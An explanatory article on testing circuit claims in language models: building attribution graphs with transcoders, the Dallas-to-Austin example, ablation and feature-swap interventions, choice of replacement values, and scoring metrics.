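# Testing circuit claims in language models by zeroing features and swapping them between prompts

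## Features, circuits and why a circuit diagram needs a causal test

A circuit is a set of internal parts of a neural network, together with the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute internally. A language model takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its circuits are usually drawn as diagrams, with labelled boxes for parts of the model's internal state and arrows for the influence of one part on another. Researchers test such a diagram by changing the model's internal state while it runs. They may set the part represented by one box to zero and check whether the model's answer gets worse. Or they may replace that part's value with the one it would have on a different prompt and check whether the answer changes to match.

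In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model may do the same, or it may have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. We can't tell which from the answer alone.

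### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each token position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions, using a set of weights called an attention pattern that determines how much each position takes from the earlier ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, using thousands of small units called neurons. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The Dallas prompt ends with the word "is", so anything the model works out at the word "Dallas" must reach that last position through attention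 to affect the answer.

Anthropic (2023) argued that such a model can't be understood neuron by neuron because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts.

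It is now less clear than it was in 2023 that researchers must move away from neurons before studying circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from learned features, and traced circuits directly on the neurons. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata admits that this figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI had put the interpretable share of neurons in an older model at about 1.7%. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, still find some neurons that are genuinely mixed, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in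 *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show one that promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The Dallas experiments did not use neurons as their units, but a circuit diagram needs a causal test whichever unit it uses.

### Features and the part they miss

The alternative to a neuron is a feature: a direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs and often has a describable meaning. Researchers find features by training a second, smaller network, called a sparse dictionary, on the activations of the first. The dictionary rewrites an activation vector as a sum:

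activation = (a₁ × d₁) + (a₂ × d₂) + (a₃ × d₃) + … + error term

Here each *a* is the activation of one feature, which is zero or positive, and each *d* is that feature's decoder vector, the fixed direction it contributes. (Real dictionaries also add a constant vector.) The error term is whatever the features don't reconstruct. The dictionary computes each *a* by comparing the incoming vector with that feature's encoder vector and setting the result to zero unless it is large enough. Training reduces the error while keeping most of the *a*'s at zero. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a dictionary often has at least 32 times as many features as the vector has entries.

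Researchers interpret and label a feature afterwards by looking at passages of text on which it is active and at the output tokens it makes more likely. Some features are active on a particular word. Others, mostly in late layers, make a particular output more likely and get labels such as "say Austin".

A sparse autoencoder, the most familiar kind of dictionary, reconstructs its own input vector. This works well for finding what the model represents at some point, but makes it hard to trace how the model got there. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a sparse autoencoder's feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function to its input. Tracing the feature back through an MLP layer therefore means accounting for all of them. They propose using a transcoder instead, which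 takes the *input* of an MLP layer and reconstructs its *output*. The formula above still holds, with the MLP's output on the left, but the features now stand in for the layer's computation, so the individual neurons no longer need to be traced.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the companion to the Dallas paper, uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so the error term is not negligible.

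### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features raised or lowered which others on one prompt, and estimates the strength of each influence. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first replace every MLP layer with its transcoder reconstruction, which gives a replacement model that runs on features. By itself, this model is a rather poor copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best version agreed with the original's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts, though the test left out easy prompts, where the original was very confident. Small errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones.

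The researchers therefore correct the copy for one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt, record the gap between the true and reconstructed MLP outputs at every layer and token position, and add these gaps back as constants. They also freeze, at their values from the original run, the attention patterns and the denominators the model uses to rescale its vectors between layers. The result, called the local replacement model, exactly reproduces the original model's output on that prompt.

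Freezing has another purpose. With attention and rescaling held constant, and the MLP neurons gone, every direct route from one feature to another is linear, meaning that doubling the first feature's activation doubles its contribution to the second. The strength of an arrow from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is then a simple product:

edge(s → t) = activation of s × weight(s → t)

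An arrow's weight sums the contributions of all the routes by which the source's decoder vectors reach the target's encoder vector, either directly through the residual stream or through the frozen attention layers. A feature's total input is the sum of the weights on all the arrows into it, including those from error terms and tokens.

In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and its weight onto a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, so the arrow between them has strength 2. A "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5, and everything else together contributes −0.5. The total input to "say Austin" is 3, and the feature is active if its threshold is below that.

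A raw graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, typically about a tenth of the nodes. Researchers then go through the remaining nodes by hand and group features that seem to play the same role on the prompt into a supernode, which they treat as one unit. On a prompt about an acronym, for instance, three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. The researchers grouped them into one supernode because only the word's first letter mattered on that prompt.

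In Lindsey and colleagues' small diagram for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" supernode excites a "Texas" supernode, and features for the word "capital" separately excite a group labelled "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both push towards "say Austin", and so towards the output Austin. If the diagram is right about the model, Texas is a real intermediate result, the model combines it with a separately represented request for a capital, and the answer depends on both. The diagram doesn't entirely rule out memorisation, because Lindsey and colleagues report that a "shortcut" exists alongside the two-step route.

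### Why the graph is only a hypothesis

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the local replacement model matches the original exactly because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models work alike, since a much worse transcoder would also match exactly, with larger error terms.

Suppose the transcoder needed no such help and gave the right output on every test prompt. There would still be a gap. Imagine two computer programs that name the capital of the state a city is in. The first looks up the city's state and then the state's capital. The second has one long table that goes directly from cities to capitals. For any city in the table, the two give the same answer, and nobody could tell them apart by asking questions. One could tell them apart by reaching inside while they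 run and changing "Texas" to "California", since only the first program has a state in it to change. (Lindsey and colleagues did more or less this to Haiku, and it answered Sacramento.)

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection to the Dallas graph, arguing that the graph explains the substitute model first and that comparing outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs. This is slightly unfair to cross-layer transcoders, which have to reproduce the output of every MLP layer and not just the final answer, and this narrows down the mechanisms they could be using. But Ameisen and colleagues concede the main point, writing that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function that goes wrong on unfamiliar inputs. They also directly measured how far the substitute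 and the original model diverge when both receive the same disturbance.

One example shows how a substitute model can give the right answer with the wrong structure. The prompt asks for the word that completes the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features excite further Copenhagen features, and elsewhere Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. The cross-layer transcoder folds the whole Copenhagen chain into features in the first layer. This makes the graph far easier to read, but if the original model does use the interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features, the graph no longer shows it.

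Freezing attention also hides part of the computation. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" token. But the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is the interesting part. People also choose the labels, the supernodes and which graphs to publish. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes.

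### Interventions, necessity and sufficiency

An intervention sets an internal activation to a value the experimenter chooses and lets the rest of the model compute from there. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses the usual notation, which comes from the study of causation, and writes M(x | do(a = ã)) for the output of model M on input x when the experimenter forces activation a to the value ã. The "do" distinguishes setting the activation from observing it. Observing that a Texas feature is active whenever the model answers Austin doesn't show that the feature contributed to the answer, because a feature that played no part could be active in the same cases. For a graph built on transcoders, the experimenter takes the feature's direction from the transcoder but makes the change in the original model and measures the effect on that model's output, so the result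 can count against the graph.

A part of the model is *necessary* for a behaviour on a given prompt if the behaviour fails when the experimenter removes that part. *Sufficiency* has two meanings in this literature. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), a circuit is sufficient if the model performs as well as before when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a weaker sense, in which activations are sufficient if copying them into a run on another prompt, where the behaviour was absent, restores the behaviour. A feature swap tests sufficiency in this weaker sense. It leaves the rest of the model intact, and the rest may be performing most of the computation behind the behaviour.

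Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. In it, part C depends on parts A and B. If C needs both, each is necessary because removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one to a run that lacks both does not bring the behaviour back. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other can take over when one is removed. The Dallas graph looks like the first case, with Texas and "say a capital" as A and B. We can expect replacing Texas with California to produce Sacramento only because the prompt still asks for a capital.

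A successful swap therefore does not identify *the* mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against going from "changing these parts changes the behaviour" to "these parts are the mechanism", because other pathways might have served equally well. Tests also shouldn't always require a mechanism to be necessary. Ameisen and colleagues often found several mechanisms contributing to an answer in parallel, and each of these can matter without being indispensable. Interventions also need a baseline for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found social emotions in a dead fish. It warns that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned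 nothing to explain.

Researchers were intervening on language models before they had interpretable features to change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the programme of describing networks as circuits of such features to work on image models in 2020, but for some years experiments on language models mostly changed whole components. In the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues (2022), the experimenter corrupts a prompt with random noise, then restores clean activations piece by piece to see which of them recover the lost fact. Others zeroed attention heads and MLP layers, or patched them by substituting their activations from a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching is more selective. Zeroing a component in a run on "The Colosseum is in" disturbs everything the component does, whereas patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the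 landmark but keeps the language and the type of question the same. A head or a layer still does many unrelated jobs, and sparse autoencoders gave researchers smaller units to change. According to Hanna and colleagues, the first feature circuits came from zeroing active features one at a time, which required a full run of the model for each. Gradient-based approximations were faster but less accurate. Transcoders with frozen attention then made the direct effects exact, at least within the substitute model. With the software library that Hanna and colleagues released in 2025, a user can specify a feature, a layer, a token position and a new value, and get the altered model's logits.

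## Turning a circuit diagram into predictions that can fail

Changing a model's internal state nearly always changes its output, and a researcher can usually find a way to fit that change to the diagram afterwards. The change tests the diagram only if the researcher has said beforehand which result would count against it. Papers on circuits often leave this vague. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions its causal claims needed. The papers tended to treat a good score on some check, such as the effect of an ablation, as causal support in itself. A second audit, with two human coders and a sample of 30, found a similar pattern, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

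### Five claims, from weak to strong

At minimum, a circuit diagram implies that the features in it affect the output. For the Dallas prompt, suppressing the "Texas" features should make Austin less likely. The claim fails if Austin's logit barely moves, or if suppressing the same number of random features lowers it just as much. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns such comparisons into formal statistical tests. In one test, the null hypothesis is that the proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour less well than 90% of random circuits do, and the researcher may reject it only if the data would be unlikely under that hypothesis.

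An arrow represents a stronger claim, that one feature acts through another. If "Dallas" acts through "Texas", suppressing "Dallas" should lower "Texas" and "say Austin" but not change "say a capital", because the diagram has no route from "Dallas" to that group. Lindsey and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They also found that suppressing the "capital" features lowered "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. If suppressing either one had lowered all the other groups, the diagram would have been wrong, or the intervention too blunt to test it.

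Even when patching produces the predicted pattern, a different circuit could explain it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an arrangement in which part A affects part C directly, while part B only takes input from A and boosts or dampens the result. Patching whole components gives the same results for this arrangement as for one in which A works entirely through B. Path patching can distinguish the two because it lets the change in A reach only one chosen target. If "say Austin" responds when the change in "Dallas" can reach it only directly, then "Dallas" does not work entirely through "Texas".

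The next claim is that *an intermediate result carries the information*. Features labelled "Texas" might pass on the influence of Dallas without representing a state, if they only push the model towards answering Austin. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in asking whether a model's explanation of its own answer depends on a particular cue in the prompt. The explanation has to depend on which cue it was, not merely on the answer the cue produced. Reading the cue off the model's activations isn't enough to show this, since the cue may be readable just because its words are in the prompt. In the Dallas example, the claim predicts that replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features will change the answer to Sacramento. It fails if the model still answers Austin or switches to something other than Sacramento.

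A researcher may go further and claim that *the parts combine by a rule*. In this example, the rule is that a state and a request for its capital together give that state's capital. This is called composition, and it predicts an answer for every pairing of a state with a question. Ten states and three questions about each give thirty predictions, most of them for pairs the researcher has not yet tried. The claim fails if the swaps follow the rule for a few familiar pairs but not for the rest.

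The last claim is that *the same circuit serves a whole family of prompts*. This claim is about scope, so it can accompany any of the others, even the weakest. An attribution graph describes one prompt, so a researcher who presents it as the way the model finds state capitals is already making this claim. If the model answers a reworded prompt correctly, and still does so after the features that matter on the Dallas prompt are removed, that is evidence against the claim.

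### One task, several circuits

The best evidence on families of prompts comes from indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with Mary, the name that appears only once. Researchers published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and it became a standard example. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested that circuit on altered prompts and notes that little earlier work had tested circuits outside the prompt format in which researchers found them.

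Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. They wrote 3,000 prompts using two name orders and 15 wordings, with 100 examples of each combination. John gives the bottle in both orders, but the prompt opens with "Mary and John" in the ABBA order and "John and Mary" in the BABA order. Their method works backwards from the answer. For each attention head involved, it finds which contributions from earlier parts of the model would have to be removed for the head to stop attending where it does. It then repeats the search on any heads that made those contributions.

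The researchers compared circuits using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all the distinct connections in two circuits that appear in only one of them. Two circuits of 150 connections each that share 100 have 200 distinct connections between them. Of these, 100 appear in only one circuit, so the distance is 100/200 = 0.5. The researchers then grouped the prompts whose circuits were close together.

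In GPT-2 Small, the prompts split cleanly into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed a larger number of small clusters, grouped by wording instead. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, prompts with the two orders separated somewhat, but without a sharp boundary.

In both GPT-2 clusters, one attention head in layer 9 copies the name to the output, but it receives different signals in each. On BABA prompts, the right name comes second in the opening pair, and four other heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues interpret as "second item in a parallel pair". On ABBA prompts, the right name comes first, so that signal can't mark it, and the layer 9 head receives more general signals about repeated and parallel structure. Another language model wrote these descriptions, and the researchers call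 them suggestive rather than conclusive, but the split between the clusters does not depend on them.

Which rewordings are safe to pool does seem to depend on the model, so there is no general list. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), using its own clustering method, found that ABBA and BABA prompts share a cluster in Qwen2.5-7B and in a Llama model, while prompts in the passive voice mostly form a separate one. A researcher who averages an ablation's effect over mixed prompts may be describing a circuit that the model uses on none of them, and can check this by reporting the effect for each prompt format separately.

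### Features, neurons or heads

Whether two prompts share a circuit also depends on how finely the researcher draws it. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, so a researcher who lists only components chooses from 156 items. There are 10,296 possible connections between them, and 658,944 if the researcher also distinguishes the channels that each connection can use. Franco and colleagues found that the clusters became more distinct at each step from components to connections to channels. If the circuits list only components, the layer-9 head appears in both, and the difference in what it receives is left out.

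The unit also limits which claims a diagram can express. Franco and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, and in their account a head in layer 18 attends to "Dallas" for a geographic association and moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. Their account has no separate Texas step, but the step from Dallas to Texas could easily happen in an MLP layer, because the method doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer's output. With no Texas box in the diagram, nobody can test the intermediate result by replacing it.

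Features do provide such a box if the dictionary has learned the right feature. In a study of rhyming poems, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyme words in only about half of the poems. For the other poems, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or the dictionary had missed the features, so failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model skipped an intermediate step.

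Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the original model and leave no error term. Late-2026 work also suggests that most neurons have a clear enough meaning to label. Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one large Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

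It is less clear how far this extends to other models. A reply by inneratom-ai, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token grew about twentyfold. Neuron diagrams of large models may therefore be very large even if they are sparse.

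Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. If zeroing one "Texas" neuron does nothing, that is only weak evidence against a "Texas" step in the circuit. The researcher therefore has to predict the effect of changing a group of neurons, and decide which neurons belong in that group.

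### Grouping before measuring

Suppose a researcher has a dozen features that might belong in the "Texas" supernode and can think of five reasonable ways to group them. If each grouping has a 10% chance of producing the predicted effect by luck, and the five outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real groupings overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but trying all five and reporting the best one still makes the test much easier to pass. The researcher can also make it easier by relabeling a group after seeing the result. For example, if suppressing the group makes the model name a Texan city instead of a capital, the researcher can rename the group "Texas cities" and count the result as a success.

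Lindsey and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their labels and supernodes before they measured the effects of any intervention. They also tried to choose which cases to study before running the interventions, so that they wouldn't select cases for their successful results. They chose from the quarter or so of graphs that gave satisfying insight, so the interventions provide little evidence about the rest. Later researchers have automated the grouping of features by checking how they respond to a set of probe prompts, which leaves less to human judgment.

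### What the prompts vary

A swap can only reveal parts of the model whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts will find the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden but miss any part that represents only that the answer should be a country.

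The Dallas experiment has a related limitation. Its donor prompt, the source of the California features, asks about the state containing Oakland, so the city, the state and the answer all change. A donor prompt about Houston would change only the city. If the "Texas" features represent the state, swapping in their counterparts from the Houston prompt should leave the answer at Austin. If the answer changes, the features carried information about the city.

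Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small variations between prompts when searching for a circuit. To confirm one, they recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to track. For state capitals, this means varying the city, the state and the question asked. The IOI results are a good reason to vary the wording too.

### Four measures that can disagree

The researcher also has to choose how to score the result. The *logit difference* is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, here Austin minus Sacramento. The *probability* of an answer takes every possible token into account:

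probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ the sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

The *KL divergence* measures how far the whole set of probabilities has moved from P, before the intervention, to Q, after it:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all tokens of P(token) × ln(P(token) ÷ Q(token))

This measure is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows with any change, whether or not the diagram predicted it. The *hit rate* is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the swap was meant to produce.

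The table below uses invented logits for a model that knows only three tokens. Both swaps are meant to turn Austin into Sacramento.

| | No intervention | Swap A | Swap B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits: Austin, Sacramento, Houston | 8, 2, 2 | 6, 4, 2 | 6, 0, 8 |
| Logit difference, Austin − Sacramento | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Probability of Austin | 99.5% | 86.7% | 11.9% |
| KL divergence from no intervention | 0 | 0.12 | 2.10 |
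| Model's answer | Austin | Austin | Houston |

Swap A had a large effect on the logit difference and swap B had none, but B lowered the probability of Austin far more than A did. A moved the model towards Sacramento, though not far enough to change its answer to Sacramento. The hit rate is zero for both swaps, because B moved the model off Austin in a direction that nobody predicted.

Such disagreements also occur in real experiments. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) scored the same patching runs on GPT-2 XL in both ways. A ratio measuring how much of the effect fell on the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. Probability can also hide parts of a model that work against the right answer. If Austin already has a probability of 99.5%, removing a part that was lowering it can add at most half a percentage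 point, but the logit difference has no such limit.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) prefers the fractional fall in logit difference to an all-or-nothing count of flipped answers. By that measure, swap A scores 67% and swap B scores 0%. The measure suits the claim that some features affect the output, because even a partial effect supports it. But the claim that replacing Texas with California gives Sacramento is about the answer itself, so the hit rate is the right test, and swap A is a near miss. If the logits moved in proportion to the strength of the swap, anything above one and a half times the original strength would make it a hit. Raising the strength until Sacramento appears therefore doesn't test the prediction. To test it, a researcher needs to fix the strength beforehand or tune it on other prompts.

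## Zeroing a feature, and what to put in its place

Zero ablation, which sets a feature to zero, has no strength setting to tune. Li (2026) gives this as the reason for using it on image models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Researchers still have to decide whether zero is the right replacement, since it is an ordinary value for a sparse feature but a very unusual one for an attention head.

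### Removing one feature

To zero a "Texas" feature on the Dallas prompt, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the logits.
2. At the dictionary's layer, use the encoder to find the feature's activation, *a*, at each token position.
3. Multiply *a* by the feature's decoder vector, *d*. The result is what the feature contributes at that position.
4. Run the model again and subtract this contribution wherever the feature is active. Leave everything else in the activation alone, including the error term.
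5. Let the later layers compute from the edited activation.
6. Compare the new logits with the recorded ones.

With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher reads *a* from the same vector that the subtraction then changes. With a transcoder, *a* comes from the MLP layer's input and the subtraction applies to its output. A single formula covers zeroing and the other replacements:

edited activation = original activation + (new value − *a*) × *d*

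Zero ablation sets the feature's activation to 0, so the edit is −*a* × *d*. Mean ablation sets it to the feature's average activation over some set of prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines both edits this way and adds them up over token positions.

Editing a feature at every position matters. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, Guo and colleagues found many features with a sizeable estimated effect on the answer that a measurement at the last position missed completely. Almost all of these features were never active there. On the Dallas prompt, a "Texas" feature might be active only at the word "Dallas", so editing only the final "is" would change nothing.

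In this example with invented numbers, the activation vector has two entries. The "Texas" feature has activation 4 and decoder vector (0.6, 0.8), so it contributes (2.4, 3.2). A "capital" feature contributes (2, 0), and the error term is (1, 0.5). The activation vector is the sum of the three, (5.4, 3.7). Zeroing "Texas" leaves (3.0, 0.5). If the rest of the model added the two entries to get Austin's logit minus Sacramento's, the ablation would lower this difference by 5.6, from 9.1 to 3.5.

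Suppose the researcher had rebuilt the activation from the remaining features and left out the error term. The result would be (2, 0), and the logit difference would fall by 7.1. But 1.5 of that fall has nothing to do with Texas, because leaving out the error term would cause it even if no feature were zeroed. This effect can be large in a real model. The 18-layer research model often changed its answer when run without its error terms.

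The error term may contain part of what the researcher is trying to remove. If the dictionary captured only some of the model's representation of Texas, keeping the error term leaves the rest in the activation after the researcher zeroes the feature. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use Texas.

The dictionary also affects what the researcher removes. Li trained several dictionaries on the same layer of an image model, each from a different random seed, and paired the features whose decoder vectors were most alike. Li then zeroed each member of a pair separately and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair matched if the second change differed from the first by no more than half the first's size. Between 12% and 70% of pairs matched, depending on the model and layer, and none did when the second dictionary had random decoder vectors. Language models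 may behave differently, but "the Texas feature" in a published experiment is still specific to the dictionary it came from.

We also can't tell what zeroing a feature will do from its association with a topic. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had ranked features by how closely their activations went with the answer. Zeroing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd, a much smaller edit, raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. They picked this example after seeing the results, but their broader comparison supports the same conclusion. Among zero ablations that had any effect, predictions from the model's gradients got the direction right 91–97% of the time, compared with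 17–35% for predictions from the statistical association.

### What each replacement tests

Unlike a feature, which can be inactive, an attention head adds some vector to the residual stream at every token position. A researcher who removes a head must therefore put something in its place, and the usual replacements test different things.

| Method | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | What happens if this part contributes nothing at all? |
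| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of prompts | What happens if it contributes the same typical value on every prompt? |
| Resample ablation | Its value on a random prompt from the set | What happens if it contributes what it would on some other prompt? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage over the set | How well can the model do if this part carries no information about the prompt? |

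The task of choosing between Mary and John illustrates the difference between zero and mean ablation. Some parts of the model may only push it towards giving a name, and these contribute much the same on every prompt in this task. Zero ablation removes that push, while mean ablation keeps it and removes only what varies between prompts, such as which name is correct. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders) therefore advises researchers to use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if they take that decision for granted.

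The same choice arises in the Dallas example. An average over prompts about many states' capitals would remove the information about Texas but keep the request for a capital. An average over prompts about Houston, Austin and San Antonio would keep the information about Texas too, so the ablation would appear to show that Texas didn't matter.

Miller and colleagues showed how much the choice of replacement can matter, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the characters' positions. Because these are the same for every input, resample ablation leaves the information intact, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information and breaks the model. An earlier paper had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the true one, and so gave lower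 scores to search methods that relied on resampling. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

They also retested the published circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small. Its discoverers had replaced everything outside the circuit with averages and found that 87% of the logit difference between the two names remained. The score fell when resampling was used instead of averaging, and when replacements were made at every token position instead of only those the circuit left out. Replacing individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores, some with a median well above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, so it isn't evidence that the circuit faithfully reproduces the model's behaviour.

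Later work suggests that the choice of replacement value matters most in tests of this kind, which keep the circuit and replace the rest. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared zero, mean and resample ablation. When the experiment removed the parts identified as important, the three methods gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When it kept only those parts, the model kept its prediction in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. According to the paper, zeroing everything else also removes the parts that suppressed the answer, which makes the circuit look better than it is.

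Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed whole circuits for six tasks in five models and reached the same conclusions when they used mean ablation instead. This gives some further reassurance about removal, but averages over many components, or agreement on a paper's general conclusions, can hide large disagreements about a single head.

### A head that mattered under only one method

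An independent researcher found such a disagreement in Gemma-2 2B in May 2026. The test concerned induction, in which a model predicts "B" after reading "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features on layer 12 and picked the feature that responded most strongly to such repetitions. To find the attention head that drove this feature, the researcher then ablated the heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 artificial prompts containing the pattern.

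| Head ablated | Change in the induction feature, zero ablation | Change, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation made head 3 look like the source of the feature. Under mean ablation, removing head 3 made the feature slightly more active, and no head changed it by more than about 14%. The researcher had drafted an account of a neat circuit with one head and one feature before trying mean ablation. The two methods agreed on head 6, whose removal lowered a different, related feature by about 30% under both.

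The researcher blamed zero ablation. A head's output is never exactly zero in training, so forcing it to zero may disturb later computation in ways that have little to do with what the head was doing. This is plausible, but the averages came from the same 2,000 prompts, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 contributes a steady signal like "this word has appeared before", the average includes that signal and mean ablation preserves it. Head 3 could then be driving the feature after all. Averaging over ordinary text, where most words are not repeats of this kind, would help distinguish the two explanations.

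The test covers one model and one layer, and the researcher did not try resampling. It is good evidence that a claim about one head can depend on the replacement value, but we can't tell from it how often this happens or which of the two results was right.

### Optimal ablation

Heimersheim and Nanda called mean ablation "slightly more principled" than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson looked for a replacement with a better justification. They start by distinguishing two ways that replacing a value can do harm. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the model needed, and *spoofing* is when the new value misleads the rest of the model. Putting a head's output from an Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt removes information about Dallas, but it may also lead later layers to treat the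 city as being in California. A zero may produce a combination of signals that did not occur in training.

To find out how important a part is, we need to measure the effect of deletion alone. Li and Janson replace the part with the constant that gives the lowest average loss over a set of prompts. They start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about any particular one, and the deletion is complete. Because it is also the least harmful constant, it keeps spoofing as low as any constant can.

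Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so they do at least as much damage as the best constant. Resample ablation uses a different value each time, but each of those values would do at least as much damage as the best constant if used throughout, so the average damage is at least as great too. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing.

On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, the median attention head or MLP layer had a loss under optimal ablation that was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of its loss under resampling and 33.0% of its loss under mean ablation. If Li and Janson are right, then for a typical component the replacement value itself caused most of the loss under all three methods, and nearly nine-tenths of it under zero ablation.

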